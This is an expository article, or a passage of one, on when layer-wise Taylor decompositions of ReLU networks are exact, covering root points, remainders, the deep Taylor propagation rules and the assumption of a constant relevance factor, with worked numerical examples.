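# When layer-wise Taylor decompositions of neural networks are exact

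## Relevance scores, root points and what makes a decomposition exact

A relevance decomposition explains a single output of a neural network by dividing it among the network's inputs. For example, if a network that recognizes cats gives an image a score of 12, each pixel gets a share of the 12, called its relevance. A heatmap of these shares shows which parts of the image account for the score. Several methods compute relevance from a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a chosen point. The approximation usually leaves an error that isn't assigned to any pixel, but for some functions and choices of point the error is zero.

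A neural network computes its output in layers. The first layer is the input itself, a list of numbers x₁, …, x_d such as the brightness of d pixels. Each unit of the next layer, or neuron, multiplies these numbers by its weights, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed activation function to the sum. In most of this literature the activation function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), which keeps a positive sum z as it is and turns a negative one into zero. Neuron j therefore has the output, or activation,

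a_j = max(0, w₁ⱼx₁ + … + w_dⱼx_d + b_j),

and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. Training sets the weights and biases, and an explanation takes them as given.

Splitting the output among the pixels would be easy without the ReLU. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) starts from a weighted sum, where the relevance of pixel p is its own term, x_p w_p. A pixel then counts only if something is present there and the classifier reacts to it. The paper contrasts this with sensitivity analysis, which scores each pixel by the squared derivative of the output. For the weighted sum, that score is w_p², which is the same for every image and describes how the output would change if the pixel changed. Once several ReLU layers lie between the pixels and the output, the formula no longer gives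 each pixel's term directly, so a method has to construct the terms.

### Conservation and positivity

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, proposed to work backwards. In layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the output neuron starts with a relevance equal to the output f(x). Each neuron's relevance then flows to the neurons that feed it, in portions that add up to the whole, and a neuron in the lower layer collects the portions that reach it from above. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, compare the process to an electrical circuit, in which conservation of current at every node guarantees conservation from one end to the other. The total is the same at every layer:

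f(x) = … = Σⱼ Rⱼ = Σᵢ Rᵢ = … = Σₚ Rₚ.

Bach and colleagues define LRP by these constraints, so many propagation rules qualify. They also show that the constraints alone allow poor decompositions. If f(x) is a sum of terms plus a bias, for example, one can divide it among the inputs in proportion to the absolute size of each term. The shares add up to f(x), but they all have its sign, so no input can count against the result.

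Later the same year, Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, turned the requirements into definitions. They consider a function f that is never negative, where f(x) = 0 means that the object is absent from the image. A heatmapping R is

- conservative if f(x) = Σₚ Rₚ(x) for every x;
- positive if Rₚ(x) ≥ 0 for every x and every pixel p;
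- consistent if it is both conservative and positive.

Under a consistent heatmapping, an image with f(x) = 0 gets a score of zero at every pixel, rather than positive and negative scores that cancel. This assumes a model in which no pixel contradicts the presence of the object. Bach and colleagues instead read negative scores as evidence against the object's presence.

Consistency is still a weak requirement, as Montavon and colleagues point out. An even split, Rₚ(x) = f(x)/d, is consistent, and so is a rule that assigns all of f(x) to the first pixel of every image. They doubt that anyone can write down all the properties a meaningful heatmap should have, so they use a mathematical model to generate the scores and check the result against the definitions.

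### The expansion and its root point

That model is the first-order Taylor expansion. For a function f that is differentiable at a point x̃,

f(x) = f(x̃) + ∇f(x̃)·(x − x̃) + ε,

where the gradient ∇f(x̃) is the list of partial derivatives of f at x̃. The product in the middle is a sum with one term per input, and these terms are the relevance scores:

Rᵢ(x) = ∂f/∂xᵢ(x̃) · (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ).

The relevance scores leave out two parts of the Taylor expansion. The zero-order term f(x̃) is the function's value at the expansion point, and the remainder ε contains all terms of second and higher order. Montavon and colleagues leave out ε because most of its terms involve several pixels at once and are hard to divide among them. The scores therefore add up to f(x) − f(x̃) − ε. The decomposition is exact when f(x̃) and ε are both zero, because the scores then add up to f(x) without rescaling.

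Economists had already encountered the same remainder. The Oaxaca decomposition, a standard tool for studying wage discrimination, splits the difference between two groups' average (log) earnings into a part due to their different characteristics and a part due to the different coefficients in their wage equations. Montavon and colleagues trace their approach to Bazen and Joutard (2013), who derived the Oaxaca decomposition as a first-order Taylor expansion in *The Taylor Decomposition* and extended it to nonlinear models. They concluded that a remainder is always present in nonlinear models unless the basis for the comparison is ad hoc or tautological. In *An Oaxaca Decomposition for Nonlinear Models*, Bazen, Joutard and Magdalou (2016) removed the remainder by replacing the slope at one point with the average slope along the straight line between the two points being compared. Deep Taylor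 decomposition uses the slope at a single point, so its remainder depends on where that point is.

At a root point, f(x̃) = 0, so the zero-order term disappears and the scores explain the difference between x and a neutral case. Bach and colleagues use classifiers that change sign at the decision boundary, so for them a root is a point of maximal uncertainty. Montavon and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a building in which the building is blurred out but the trees and sky are unchanged. Both groups want the root to be close to x.

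However, it is not enough for the expansion point to be close to x. Sensitivity analysis amounts to expanding f at a point infinitesimally close to x. The function is nearly linear over this distance, so the remainder vanishes, but almost all of f(x) ends up in the zero-order term.

Montavon and colleagues observe that for a continuously differentiable function the gradient at the nearest root points in the same direction as x − x̃, which makes the scores positive, though a remainder may still break conservation. If a function is never negative, every root is a minimum, and if the function is also differentiable there, its gradient is zero and so are all the scores. A useful root must therefore lie at a kink, where the slope jumps, or the search must stop before f reaches zero. Montavon and colleagues stopped the search early when they tested the plain Taylor method on a network with 400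 hidden neurons that detects handwritten digits, taking the nearest point where the output was below a tenth of f(x). The resulting heatmaps lost a large fraction of the relevance. The zero-order term accounts for less than a tenth of f(x), so the rest of the loss must come from the remainder.

### Linear, affine and piecewise affine functions

A linear function, in the strict sense, is a weighted sum w·x. An affine function adds a constant, w·x + b. Papers on neural networks often call both of them linear. Both have the gradient w everywhere, so the remainder ε is zero for any expansion point, but their roots differ. A linear function is zero at the origin, so expanding it there gives the exact scores wᵢxᵢ. An affine function equals b at the origin, so its expansion there also has a zero-order term, b.

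Take f(x) = 2x₁ + x₂ − 2 at the point (2, 1), where its value is 3. Expanding at the origin gives scores of 4 and 1, which add up to 5, with −2 left over. Expanding at a root always gives scores that add up to 3, but the split depends on the root. The root (1, 0) gives 2 and 1, the root (½, 1) gives 3 and 0, and the root (0, 2) gives 4 and −1. All three decompositions are exact, although the last is not positive because one of its scores is negative. The expansion provides no criterion for choosing among them.

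The bias causes the same problem in LRP. The basic rule of Bach and colleagues distributes relevance in proportion to the signed terms wᵢxᵢ, so the shares from a neuron add up to Rⱼ(1 − bⱼ/zⱼ), where zⱼ is the neuron's sum including the bias. In the example, this is 3 × (1 + 2/3) = 5, so the bias has added relevance that was not in the output. Bach and colleagues suggest redistributing the difference over the inputs if necessary. Splitting the −2 equally between the two inputs turns 4 and 1 into 3 and 0, which happens to be the exact decomposition at the root (½, 1).

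A ReLU network is piecewise affine, meaning that its input space divides into regions and the network is a single affine function on each, with its own weights and constant. In *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Sixt and Landgraf (2022) define the region of x as the set of points reachable from x along a path on which the gradient stays the same. (They call it a linear region, but "affine region" is more accurate.) If the root point x̃ lies in the affine region of x, the Taylor remainder is zero. They argue that the root point must lie there because the gradient in another region can be quite different, so the error is unbounded.

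For a given network one can say exactly how large the error is. Follow the straight line from x̃ to x. Along this line f is a continuous function of the distance travelled, made of straight pieces with slopes s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The first-order expansion extends the initial slope s₀ all the way to x. At the k-th kink the true slope changes from sₖ₋₁ to sₖ, and the change acts over the whole distance dₖ that remains between the kink and x. It therefore adds (sₖ − sₖ₋₁)dₖ to the difference between the function and its expansion, and over all the kinks

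ε = Σₖ (sₖ − sₖ₋₁) dₖ.

Each kink costs the jump in slope times the distance from the kink to x. The smallest example is a single ReLU, max(0, z), at z = 1, where its value is 1:

| Expansion point | Zero-order term | First-order term | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| z = −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| z = 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| z = 0, slope taken from the right | 0 | 1 | 0 |

At z = 1, a ReLU outputs 1. The point −1 is a root, but the slope there is zero, so an expansion at that point predicts 0. The line from −1 to 1 crosses the kink at 0, where the slope rises by 1 with a distance of 1 left, so the remainder is the whole output. An expansion at 0.9 has the right slope, but its zero-order term accounts for most of the output. Only an expansion at the kink works, using the slope from the active side, where the ReLU is positive. Samek and colleagues make this precise by placing the expansion point where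 the neuron's output is positive but infinitesimally small.

The row for z = −1 also illustrates an objection that Sixt and Landgraf raise against the 2015 paper. Montavon and colleagues require biases to be zero or negative, which guarantees that the origin is a root of every neuron. With a bias of −1, the neuron's output and gradient are both zero at the origin, and any input that activates the neuron lies in another affine region. A point x̃ where f(x̃) = 0 is therefore not always a usable root point.

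A root in the same affine region as x is the reliable condition for exactness, but the formula for ε shows that it is not strictly necessary, because slope jumps of opposite sign can cancel. For example, the function z + max(0, z − 1) − 2·max(0, z − 2) has the value 3 at z = 3, and its expansion at 0 also gives 3, although the line from 0 to 3 crosses two kinks. The first kink adds 1 × 2 and the second subtracts 2 × 1. This cancellation is a coincidence and fails at z = 3.1, where the function is still 3 but the expansion gives 3.1. It cannot happen with a single ReLU neuron, because the slope only increases along any line that crosses the neuron's kink.

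Some deep networks always have a root of this kind. In their 2017 tutorial, Montavon and colleagues give the example of piecewise linear functions with f(tx) = t·f(x) for all t ≥ 0, such as ReLU networks without biases. For these functions, a point just off the origin in the direction of x lies in the same linear region as x and has a value close to zero. The scores then become gradient × input, which is each input multiplied by the derivative of the output with respect to it.

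### Repeating the expansion layer by layer

A good root is generally hard to find for deep networks. The search for the nearest one is slow and may fail because the optimization problem may not be convex. Bach and colleagues also warn that the nearest root can be an image that looks the same as x to a person, which makes the difference x − x̃ uninformative. Sixt and Landgraf think the more general problem is the size of the affine regions, whose number can grow exponentially with the depth of the network.

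Deep Taylor decomposition replaces the one difficult expansion with many small ones. Suppose that the relevance Rⱼ of each neuron in some layer is a function of the activations aᵢ in the layer below. One picks a root ã⁽ʲ⁾ for each of these functions, expands it there, and adds up what each lower neuron receives:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ ∂Rⱼ/∂aᵢ(ã⁽ʲ⁾) · (aᵢ − ãᵢ⁽ʲ⁾).

The same step then applies to each lower layer in turn, down to the pixels. If every step is conservative, so is the whole decomposition, and the same holds for positivity. Bach and colleagues had regarded layer-wise Taylor expansion as an approximate version of LRP, which itself needs no second point besides the input. Montavon and colleagues wanted to derive the propagation rules from the Taylor expansion.

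The step expands Rⱼ, the relevance of the upper neuron, which need not behave like the neuron's activation. Samek and colleagues write it as the activation times a positive factor, Rⱼ = aⱼcⱼ. If cⱼ is constant, Rⱼ is a ReLU neuron with rescaled weights and bias, and the kink formula applies. If cⱼ changes with the activations below, the product is in general curved, and there can be a remainder even when no kink lies between the root and the data. For example, with one positive input x and aⱼ = cⱼ = x, the relevance is x². Its slope at the root 0 is zero, so the expansion passes on none of the relevance.

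A step is thus exact only if the upper-layer relevance is piecewise affine in the activations below and the root lies in the same affine region as those activations, or on the edge of that region with the slope taken from inside. Samek and colleagues consider cⱼ approximately constant because it depends only weakly on any one activation. Sixt and Landgraf answer that no factor can be constant over all inputs, and that even a local approximation holds only if the root stays in the region of the data. In a network that sums the activations of a single layer of ReLU neurons, cⱼ is 1, so it is constant.

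## Exact rules for one layer of ReLU units (2015)

Montavon and colleagues derived their propagation rules on a small network in which every expansion can be exact. This network, which they call a detection-pooling network, has one layer of ReLU neurons that detect features in the input and one output that sums their activations, f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ. They require every bias bⱼ to be zero or negative, so that an input of all zeros activates no neuron and gives an output of zero.

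The backward pass takes two steps. The upper step divides the output's relevance, f(x), among the neurons. Because f(x) is the sum of the activations, it is linear in them, and its first-order Taylor expansion has no remainder. The roots of f(x) are the points where the activations add up to zero. ReLU activations are never negative, so the only root the layer can produce is the point where they are all zero. Every derivative is 1, so each neuron receives a relevance equal to its own activation, Rⱼ = aⱼ.

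The lower step divides each Rⱼ among the inputs. Since Rⱼ equals aⱼ, the function to expand is the ReLU neuron. The factor cⱼ is 1 here, but in deeper networks its variation can make the expansion inexact.

### One formula for every root

With the index j dropped, an active neuron has weights w, bias b, and positive relevance R = w·x + b. (An inactive neuron has zero relevance, so x is already a root, and the difference x − x̃ and all the scores are zero.) The points x̃ where the neuron's sum is zero, w·x̃ + b = 0, form a hyperplane, which is a line for two inputs and a plane for three.

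To pick one of these points, choose a direction v and move from x along it until the sum reaches zero. The root then has the form x̃ = x + tv for some number t. Inserting this into the equation of the hyperplane gives R + t(w·v) = 0, so t = −R/(w·v) and

x − x̃ = R v / (w·v).

The gradient of an active neuron is w. Multiplying each component of the difference by the matching weight gives the score of input i:

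Rᵢ = wᵢvᵢ / (w·v) · R.

The formula works for every direction except those with w·v = 0, which run parallel to the hyperplane and never reach it.

Relevance is conserved for any direction v, because the products wᵢvᵢ add up to w·v, so the fractions add up to 1 and the scores add up to R. Each input's final score is the sum of its scores from all the neurons, and these final scores add up to Σⱼ Rⱼ = f(x). Each neuron has its own root, so the heatmap generally has no single reference image.

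Whether the scores are all zero or positive depends on the direction v. Since R is positive, a score is negative exactly when wᵢvᵢ and w·v have opposite signs. A neuron therefore has no negative scores only if every nonzero wᵢvᵢ has the same sign as w·v. This means each input's change from the root to x must either raise the neuron's sum or leave it unchanged.

The ReLU has its kink at the hyperplane, so the derivation takes the gradient from the active side, as in the earlier example of a single ReLU. *Deep Taylor Decomposition of Neural Networks* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2016) instead places the root slightly inside the active side. If the neuron's output at the root is δ, the scores add up to R − δ, which approaches R as δ shrinks.

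### The w²-, z⁺- and z^B-rules

Each 2015 derivation consists of drawing a line or segment from x, checking that it stays within the permitted inputs and contains a root, and inserting its direction into the formula. The permitted inputs depend on the layer.

If the inputs can be any real numbers, Montavon and colleagues choose the root nearest to x. The shortest way to a hyperplane is perpendicular to it, which means along the weights. Setting v = w gives the w²-rule:

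Rᵢ = wᵢ² / Σₖ wₖ² · R.

The shares are squares divided by a sum of squares, so none of them is negative. The line always meets the hyperplane, regardless of the bias and the signs of the inputs. The condition b ≤ 0 is needed only when all the weights are zero and the formula becomes 0/0. The neuron's sum is then b, so the condition ensures that the neuron is inactive and there is no relevance to distribute.

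The w²-rule splits a neuron's relevance in the same proportions for every input, because the shares depend only on the weights. Older methods for ranking a network's input variables used absolute weights in a similar way. Montavon and colleagues point out that their rule still explains individual inputs, since the relevance R it distributes varies between inputs. In the 2016 paper, they summarize the rule as sensitivity times saliency, meaning that, up to a constant, it multiplies the squared derivative by the neuron's activation.

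Inputs that come from another ReLU layer are never negative, and the nearest root may have negative coordinates. Finding the nearest root without negative coordinates would require solving an optimization problem. Montavon and colleagues settle for a direction that always leads to a permitted root, though not necessarily to the nearest one. They shrink the inputs with positive weights towards zero and leave the others alone, so vᵢ is xᵢ where wᵢ > 0 and zero elsewhere. If wᵢ⁺ is the positive part of the weight, max(0, wᵢ), the result is the z⁺-rule:

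Rᵢ = xᵢwᵢ⁺ / Σₖ xₖwₖ⁺ · R.

The proof needs both b ≤ 0 and nonnegative inputs. At the far end of the segment, the neuron's sum contains only the bias and the terms with negative weights. None of these is positive, so the sum is zero or negative there. Since it is positive at x, it must reach zero somewhere on the segment. Nonnegative inputs also ensure that no share is negative. If the denominator is zero, no input contributes positively, and since b ≤ 0, the neuron is inactive. Bach and colleagues had already proposed the same rule on heuristic grounds, as the special case of their αβ-rule that ignores negative contributions (α = 1, β = 0).

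A bias of zero or below guarantees a permitted root for every nonnegative input that activates the neuron, but this condition is stricter than a single input requires. The root search reduces each input with a positive weight by the fraction R / Σₖ xₖwₖ⁺. These inputs stay nonnegative as long as the fraction is at most 1, which is the case exactly when the bias and the negative terms add up to zero or less. An input can therefore have a permitted root even with a slightly positive bias, if the negative terms outweigh it.

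Pixels have a smallest and a largest value, lᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ hᵢ, and Montavon and colleagues assume that zero lies between these limits. They search towards the image with the lowest possible sum, in which every pixel with a positive weight is at its lower limit and every pixel with a negative weight is at its upper limit. All the terms of the sum at that corner are zero or negative, and so is the bias, which means that the segment contains a root. If wᵢ⁻ is the negative part of the weight, min(0, wᵢ), the scores are

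Rᵢ = qᵢ / Σₖ qₖ · R, with qᵢ = xᵢwᵢ − lᵢwᵢ⁺ − hᵢwᵢ⁻.

This is the z^B-rule, where B stands for the box of permitted images. The rule is positive because qᵢ equals (xᵢ − lᵢ)wᵢ⁺ + (xᵢ − hᵢ)wᵢ⁻. Neither product can be negative, since both factors are zero or positive in the first and zero or negative in the second. If every qᵢ is zero, the image is already at the corner in every pixel that has a nonzero weight, and the neuron is inactive. The additional terms here ensure positivity, whereas Bach and colleagues had added a term to the denominator of one of their rules only to prevent division by numbers close to zero.

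Moving straight towards the origin gives a further rule. With v = x, the scores are

Rᵢ = xᵢwᵢ / Σₖ xₖwₖ · R.

The segment from x to the origin lies in all three input domains, and b ≤ 0 again guarantees that the segment contains a root. This signed rule is conservative, but it gives a negative score to any input that lowers the neuron's sum. It has the same numerators as the basic rule of Bach and colleagues, but its denominator leaves out the bias, so the bias does not change the total relevance.

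### Several exact answers for one neuron

A neuron with weights (1, −1) and a bias of −0.5 outputs 2 − 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for the input (2, 1). For the z^B-rule, suppose both inputs are pixels with values between 0 and 2.

| Rule | Direction v | Root x̃ | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | (1, −1) | (1.75, 1.25) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| z⁺ | (2, 0) | (1.5, 1) | (0.5, 0) |
| z^B | (2, −1) | (1.67, 1.17) | (0.33, 0.17) |
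| signed | (2, 1) | (1, 0.5) | (1, −0.5) |

The scores in every row add up to 0.5, and the remainder and zero-order term are always zero. All the decompositions are therefore exact, but they give different scores to x₂, the input with the negative weight. The w²-rule gives it half of the relevance, because x₂ falls from 1.25 at the root to 1 in the data, which raises the output. The z⁺-rule gives it zero, because x₂ is the same at the root and in the data. The signed rule gives it −0.5, because x₂ rises from 0.5 at the root to 1 in the data, which lowers the output.

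Exactness also allows scores far outside this range, as long as they add up to R and inputs with zero weight get a score of zero. Setting vᵢ = Rᵢ/wᵢ for the other inputs makes the general formula return the chosen scores. In the example, expanding at the root (−98, −98.5) gives scores of 100 and −99.5.

Requiring nonnegative roots rules out this extreme case. Requiring nonnegative scores as well still leaves all the roots between (1.5, 1) and (2, 1.5), which produce every split of the 0.5 from (0.5, 0) to (0, 0.5). Choosing the nearest root would select the w²-rule here, since its root has no negative coordinates. Yet for nonnegative inputs Montavon and colleagues propose the z⁺-rule, whose root in this case is farther from the data. The advantage of the z⁺-rule is that its root is always permitted, though it is not always the best one. Sixt and Landgraf similarly object that the input domain,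 the main criterion for choosing a rule in the 2015 work, does not determine a unique root, and they conclude that there is no principled way to choose one.

### Positive biases and the zero gradient at the origin

A positive bias can leave a neuron without any permitted root. If a neuron has one nonnegative input x = 1, with weight 2 and bias 1, its output is 3, and 2x + 1 is zero only at x = −½, a value that an input from a ReLU layer can never have. The z⁺-rule still assigns all 3 to the input, because its share of the positive weighted input is 2/2 = 1. This score equals the output and is an exact expansion at −½, but setting the input to zero, its lowest possible value, lowers the output by only 2.

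In other cases the z⁺-rule is undefined. For example, a neuron with weight −1, bias 1 and input 0.5 outputs 0.5, but its input makes no positive contribution. The rule then gives 0/0 and cannot assign the relevance to any input.

Montavon and colleagues faced this problem when they applied the method to large image classifiers that other groups had trained and that had positive biases. To work around it, they treated a positive bias as an additional neuron that can receive relevance, which adds max(0, b) to the denominator of the z⁺- and z^B-rules. In the example with an output of 3, the input now gets 2/3 of the relevance, which is 2, and the bias gets the remaining 1. In the example that led to 0/0, the bias gets all the relevance.

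The workaround is an exact expansion if one treats the bias as an additional input and moves it towards zero with the others when searching for the root. However, the bias is a constant that no change to the real inputs can reduce, and the scores of the real inputs no longer add up to the output. In their 2017 tutorial, Montavon and colleagues recommend avoiding the problem by forcing biases to be zero or negative during training. They add that negative biases make the activations sparser, which helps to separate the relevance of different neurons.

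Sixt and Landgraf object to the bias condition itself, because strictly negative biases make the gradient at the origin zero, so an expansion of the whole network there would assign no relevance to any input. Their objection is correct as a criticism of the stated motive for the condition.

The rules for individual neurons don't depend on it, however, because they expand where the segment crosses the hyperplane, not at the origin, and use the gradient from the active side. For example, the signed rule's segment ends at the origin, but its root in the worked example is (1, 0.5), where the neuron is just about to become active. The derivation uses the origin only to prove that the segment crosses the hyperplane, and for this it is enough that the neuron's sum at the origin is zero or negative. If the bias is zero, the signed rule's root is the origin, but the origin then lies on the edge of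 the active region, and the gradient from inside is still w. Sixt and Landgraf themselves accept every point on the active side as a valid expansion point for a single neuron, and the roots lie on the boundary of this set.

### The experiment on handwritten digits

Montavon and colleagues tested the rules on images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They placed two digits side by side in a 28 × 56 pixel image. One was a distractor from 4 to 9, and the task was to detect whether the other was a digit from 0 to 3. The network had 400 ReLU neurons and a single output, trained to be 100 if there was a digit to detect and 0 otherwise. These fixed targets meant that all positive examples had about the same amount of relevance to distribute. The biases started at zero and were constrained never to become positive during the 300,000 training iterations.

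They compared the w²-rule and the z^B-rule with sensitivity analysis and with the plain Taylor method, which searches for a single root of the whole network. Pixel values ranged from −0.5 for black to 1.5 for white, which set the limits for the z^B-rule. They could not use the z⁺-rule because it needs nonnegative inputs. For each image, they compared the sum of the pixel scores with the output and counted how often scores were negative.

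| Method | Conservation | Positivity | Appearance of the heatmaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity analysis | no | yes, since the scores are squares | unbalanced, with considerable relevance at the empty border |
| Plain Taylor, nearest root | no, it lost a large fraction | mostly | selective but incomplete |
| w²-rule | yes | yes | blurred and not perfectly aligned with the digits |
| z^B-rule | yes | yes | blurred, but complete and well aligned |

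All four methods placed most of the relevance on the digit to be detected. The plain Taylor method's scores were mostly, but not all, positive. The argument that a nearest root gives positive scores doesn't apply to ReLU networks because they have kinks, and Montavon and colleagues claim that the method gives positive scores only with a smooth approximation of the ReLU.

For the w²- and z^B-rules, conservation and positivity follow from the algebra in any detection-pooling network with biases at or below zero, including one with random weights that can't recognize digits. The perfect scores on these two properties therefore confirm that the implementation was correct, but they aren't evidence that the heatmaps are good. The heatmaps from the two rules differed in quality even though both rules scored perfectly.

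The formulas suggest why. A w²-heatmap is a sum of 400 fixed patterns, one for each neuron, and the image affects only how strongly each pattern counts, so the sum is unlikely to follow the outline of a particular digit closely. The z^B-rule also uses the pixel values. A black pixel with a positive weight receives no relevance from a neuron, while a black pixel with a negative weight receives a share proportional to 2|wᵢ|, because a white pixel there would have lowered the neuron's sum. This may partly explain why the z^B-rule spread relevance over more pixels than the plain Taylor method did.

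Montavon and colleagues also compared their heatmaps with those from the earlier LRP rules, on this network and on deeper ones. The deep Taylor heatmaps looked similar in all settings, whereas the best parameters for LRP varied between settings, and some choices produced a lot of negative relevance on MNIST. But the LRP heatmaps were sharper and tended to assign very little relevance to irrelevant parts of the image. They called LRP superior in these respects and left the reason to future work. The 2017 journal version keeps the rules for one layer but replaces this experiment with one on a network with two layers of ReLU neurons.

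## Extending the decomposition to deep networks (2015–2017)

With a single layer of ReLU neurons, each hidden neuron's relevance equals its activation, so it is an explicit function of the inputs. In a deeper network, the backward pass gives each hidden neuron only a number, such as a relevance of 0.5. Another Taylor expansion also requires knowing how that relevance would change with the activations in the layer below, because the scores depend on the slope of the relevance and the location of a root.

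A function with this information always exists, because the activations of one layer determine everything above it, including the relevance that the rules propagate back. But evaluating it takes a forward and a backward pass through all the layers above. Montavon and colleagues point out that a neuron's relevance depends on its context as well as on the pattern it detects. For example, a neuron that responds to thin lines might be relevant to the output "cat" when the lines are whiskers, but not when they are part of a fence.

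The 2017 journal version defines the method by assuming that the relevance can still be decomposed in terms of the layer below alone. It then proposes two relevance models, simpler functions that stand in for the true relevance. Both have the structure of the one-layer network, so the same propagation rules apply.

### The trained min–max model

The first model is a small network that learns to predict the relevance Rₖ of a hidden unit k. Its inputs are the activations aᵢ of the layer below and the relevances Rₗ of the neurons above:

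R̂ₖ = Σⱼ yⱼ, with yⱼ = max(0, Σᵢ aᵢvᵢⱼ + βⱼ) and βⱼ = min(0, Σₗ Rₗuₗⱼ + dⱼ).

The weights v and u and the constants d are learned by minimizing the mean squared difference between R̂ₖ and Rₖ over the data. The bias βⱼ supplies context from the upper layers. If those layers detect nothing that matches the feature, βⱼ can become negative enough to keep yⱼ at zero. Because βⱼ can never be positive, each yⱼ satisfies the bias condition of the one-layer rules even if the original network does not.

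Each yⱼ receives a relevance equal to its own value, which the w²-, z⁺- or z^B-rule then passes down using the learned weights v. The resulting scores add up to the prediction R̂ₖ, so if the true relevance is 10 and the model predicts 9.6, the lower layer receives 9.6. Montavon and colleagues therefore call the method approximately conservative, with an error that depends on how well the model fits.

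Besides the fitting error, Montavon and colleagues introduce another approximation by holding the bias βⱼ fixed. This bias depends on the relevances above, which depend on the activations aᵢ, so it would change as the activations move toward a root. They treat the dependence as weak.

The main drawback of this approach is the amount of computation it needs. A large network may have taken weeks or months to train, and explaining it would require training a relevance model for each neuron as well. The training problem is also nonconvex in general, so two runs may produce different models and different heatmaps.

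### The training-free model

The second model needs no training because it uses the form of the z⁺-rule. Suppose this rule has already distributed the relevance of an upper layer, whose neurons have the index k. Every share that neuron j receives contains its activation aⱼ as a factor, so its total relevance is

Rⱼ = aⱼcⱼ, with cⱼ = Σₖ wⱼₖ⁺Rₖ / Σⱼ′ aⱼ′wⱼ′ₖ⁺.

If cⱼ were a positive constant, Rⱼ would be an ordinary ReLU neuron with its weights and bias multiplied by cⱼ. In the 2017 tutorial, Montavon and colleagues call this a relevance neuron. This scaling does not move the hyperplane where the neuron's sum is zero, so the roots do not change. The factor also cancels from the shares, as Sixt and Landgraf note in their restatement of the model. The one-layer rules therefore apply unchanged to each hidden layer.

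The tutorial's argument that cⱼ is nearly constant works from the top of the network downwards. The relevance of the output is the output itself, so its factor is 1. For any lower layer, inserting Rₖ = aₖcₖ gives

cⱼ = Σₖ wⱼₖ⁺ · [max(0, Σⱼ′ aⱼ′wⱼ′ₖ + bₖ) / Σⱼ′ aⱼ′wⱼ′ₖ⁺] · cₖ.

The weights and biases are constants, and cₖ is approximately constant by the previous step. The activation aⱼ is only one of many terms in the sums over j′, and the result is then summed over k. Montavon and colleagues describe the influence of aⱼ as "diluted by two nested sums" and conclude that cⱼ is approximately constant too. The same argument then applies to the next layer down.

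The journal version covers networks that group neurons into pools and pass on a single value per pool. For these networks, the factor also includes a pooling ratio, the pool's output divided by the sum of its activations. This ratio is always 1 for sum-pooling. For other kinds of pooling, Montavon and colleagues observe that the ratio does not change if all activations in the pool grow in the same proportion or are swapped with one another. They argue that in a large pool, independent variations of the neurons amount to such swaps.

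This argument is less convincing for small pools. For example, if a max-pool, which outputs its largest activation, has four neurons that each have activation 1, the ratio is 1/4. If one activation rises to 2, the pool outputs 2, but a model with a fixed ratio of 1/4 predicts 5/4.

### Testing the constancy assumption

A small example shows how far the factor can be from constant. An upper neuron with weights 1, 1 and −1 and no bias has the output a₁ + a₂ − a₃. If its relevance equals its output, the z⁺-rule gives the first neuron below it

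R₁ = a₁/(a₁ + a₂) · (a₁ + a₂ − a₃).

In the following table, a₁ varies while a₂ and a₃ stay at 1. The model holds c₁ constant at 0.5, its value at (1, 1, 1). All slopes are with respect to a₁, and the slope at a₁ = 0 is taken from the active side.

| a₁ | True relevance R₁ | True factor c₁ | Relevance in the model, 0.5a₁ | True slope | Slope in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
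| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.333 | 0.667 | 1 | 0.889 | 0.5 |

The model is correct at the data point (1, 1, 1), but its slope there is too small. At (2, 1, 1), it predicts a relevance of 1 instead of 1.333. The relevance is curved because the z⁺-rule divides by a sum that contains a₁. With a₂ and a₃ at 1, R₁ = a₁²/(a₁ + 1). Kinks cannot explain the difference, because the upper neuron is active between the two points and its output there is a single affine function.

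The curvature matters in the next Taylor step. Suppose that a₁ = max(0, x) for a single input x = 1, and that a₂ and a₃ do not depend on x. The z⁺-rule uses the root x = 0 and assigns the whole relevance of 0.5 to x. The true relevance R₁ has a slope of zero at that root, so its first-order expansion there assigns nothing to x and leaves the whole 0.5 in the remainder. The z⁺-rule's assignment is reasonable, since x is the neuron's only input, but it does not come from a Taylor expansion of R₁.

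Sixt and Landgraf require the root of a local approximation to lie in the same affine region as the data. For the z⁺-rule, this condition is not sufficient when the region is the one on which the network's output is affine. In the example, c₁ rises from 0.5 to 0.667 within that region.

How much the dilution argument helps depends on the upper neuron's inputs. Let P be the sum of its positive contributions, and let N be the amount that its negative contributions and its negative bias subtract, so that its output is P − N. If the neuron's own factor is constant, a lower neuron that supplies a fraction s of P has a relevance whose true slope exceeds the model's slope by the relative amount

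s · N / (P − N).

In the example, s is 1/2 and both N and P − N are 1, so the true slope is 50% larger than the model's. With 100 positive contributions of 1 and an N of 50, the true slope is only 1% larger, which supports the dilution argument for wide layers. But if N is 99, the upper neuron is barely active and the true slope is almost twice the model's, even though each lower neuron contributes only a hundredth of P.

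The formula also assumes that only one activation changes. Moving toward a root changes the activations one layer further down, which usually feed many neurons, so many activations change together. If all 100 positive contributions double while N stays at 50, the factor rises from 0.5 to 0.75. Adding neurons would not reduce this effect. The factor stays the same if all positive and negative contributions grow in the same proportion and there is no bias.

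If N is zero, the relative error is zero as well. The z⁺-rule then passes on each contribution unchanged, and the factor is constant as long as the upper neuron's own factor is. An example from the 2017 tutorial satisfies this condition, although Montavon and colleagues use it to make a different point. They write the larger of two nonnegative inputs, max(x₁, x₂), as a network with two layers of ReLU neurons:

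max(0, 0.5·max(0, x₁ − x₂) + 0.5·max(0, x₂ − x₁) + 0.5·max(0, x₁ + x₂)).

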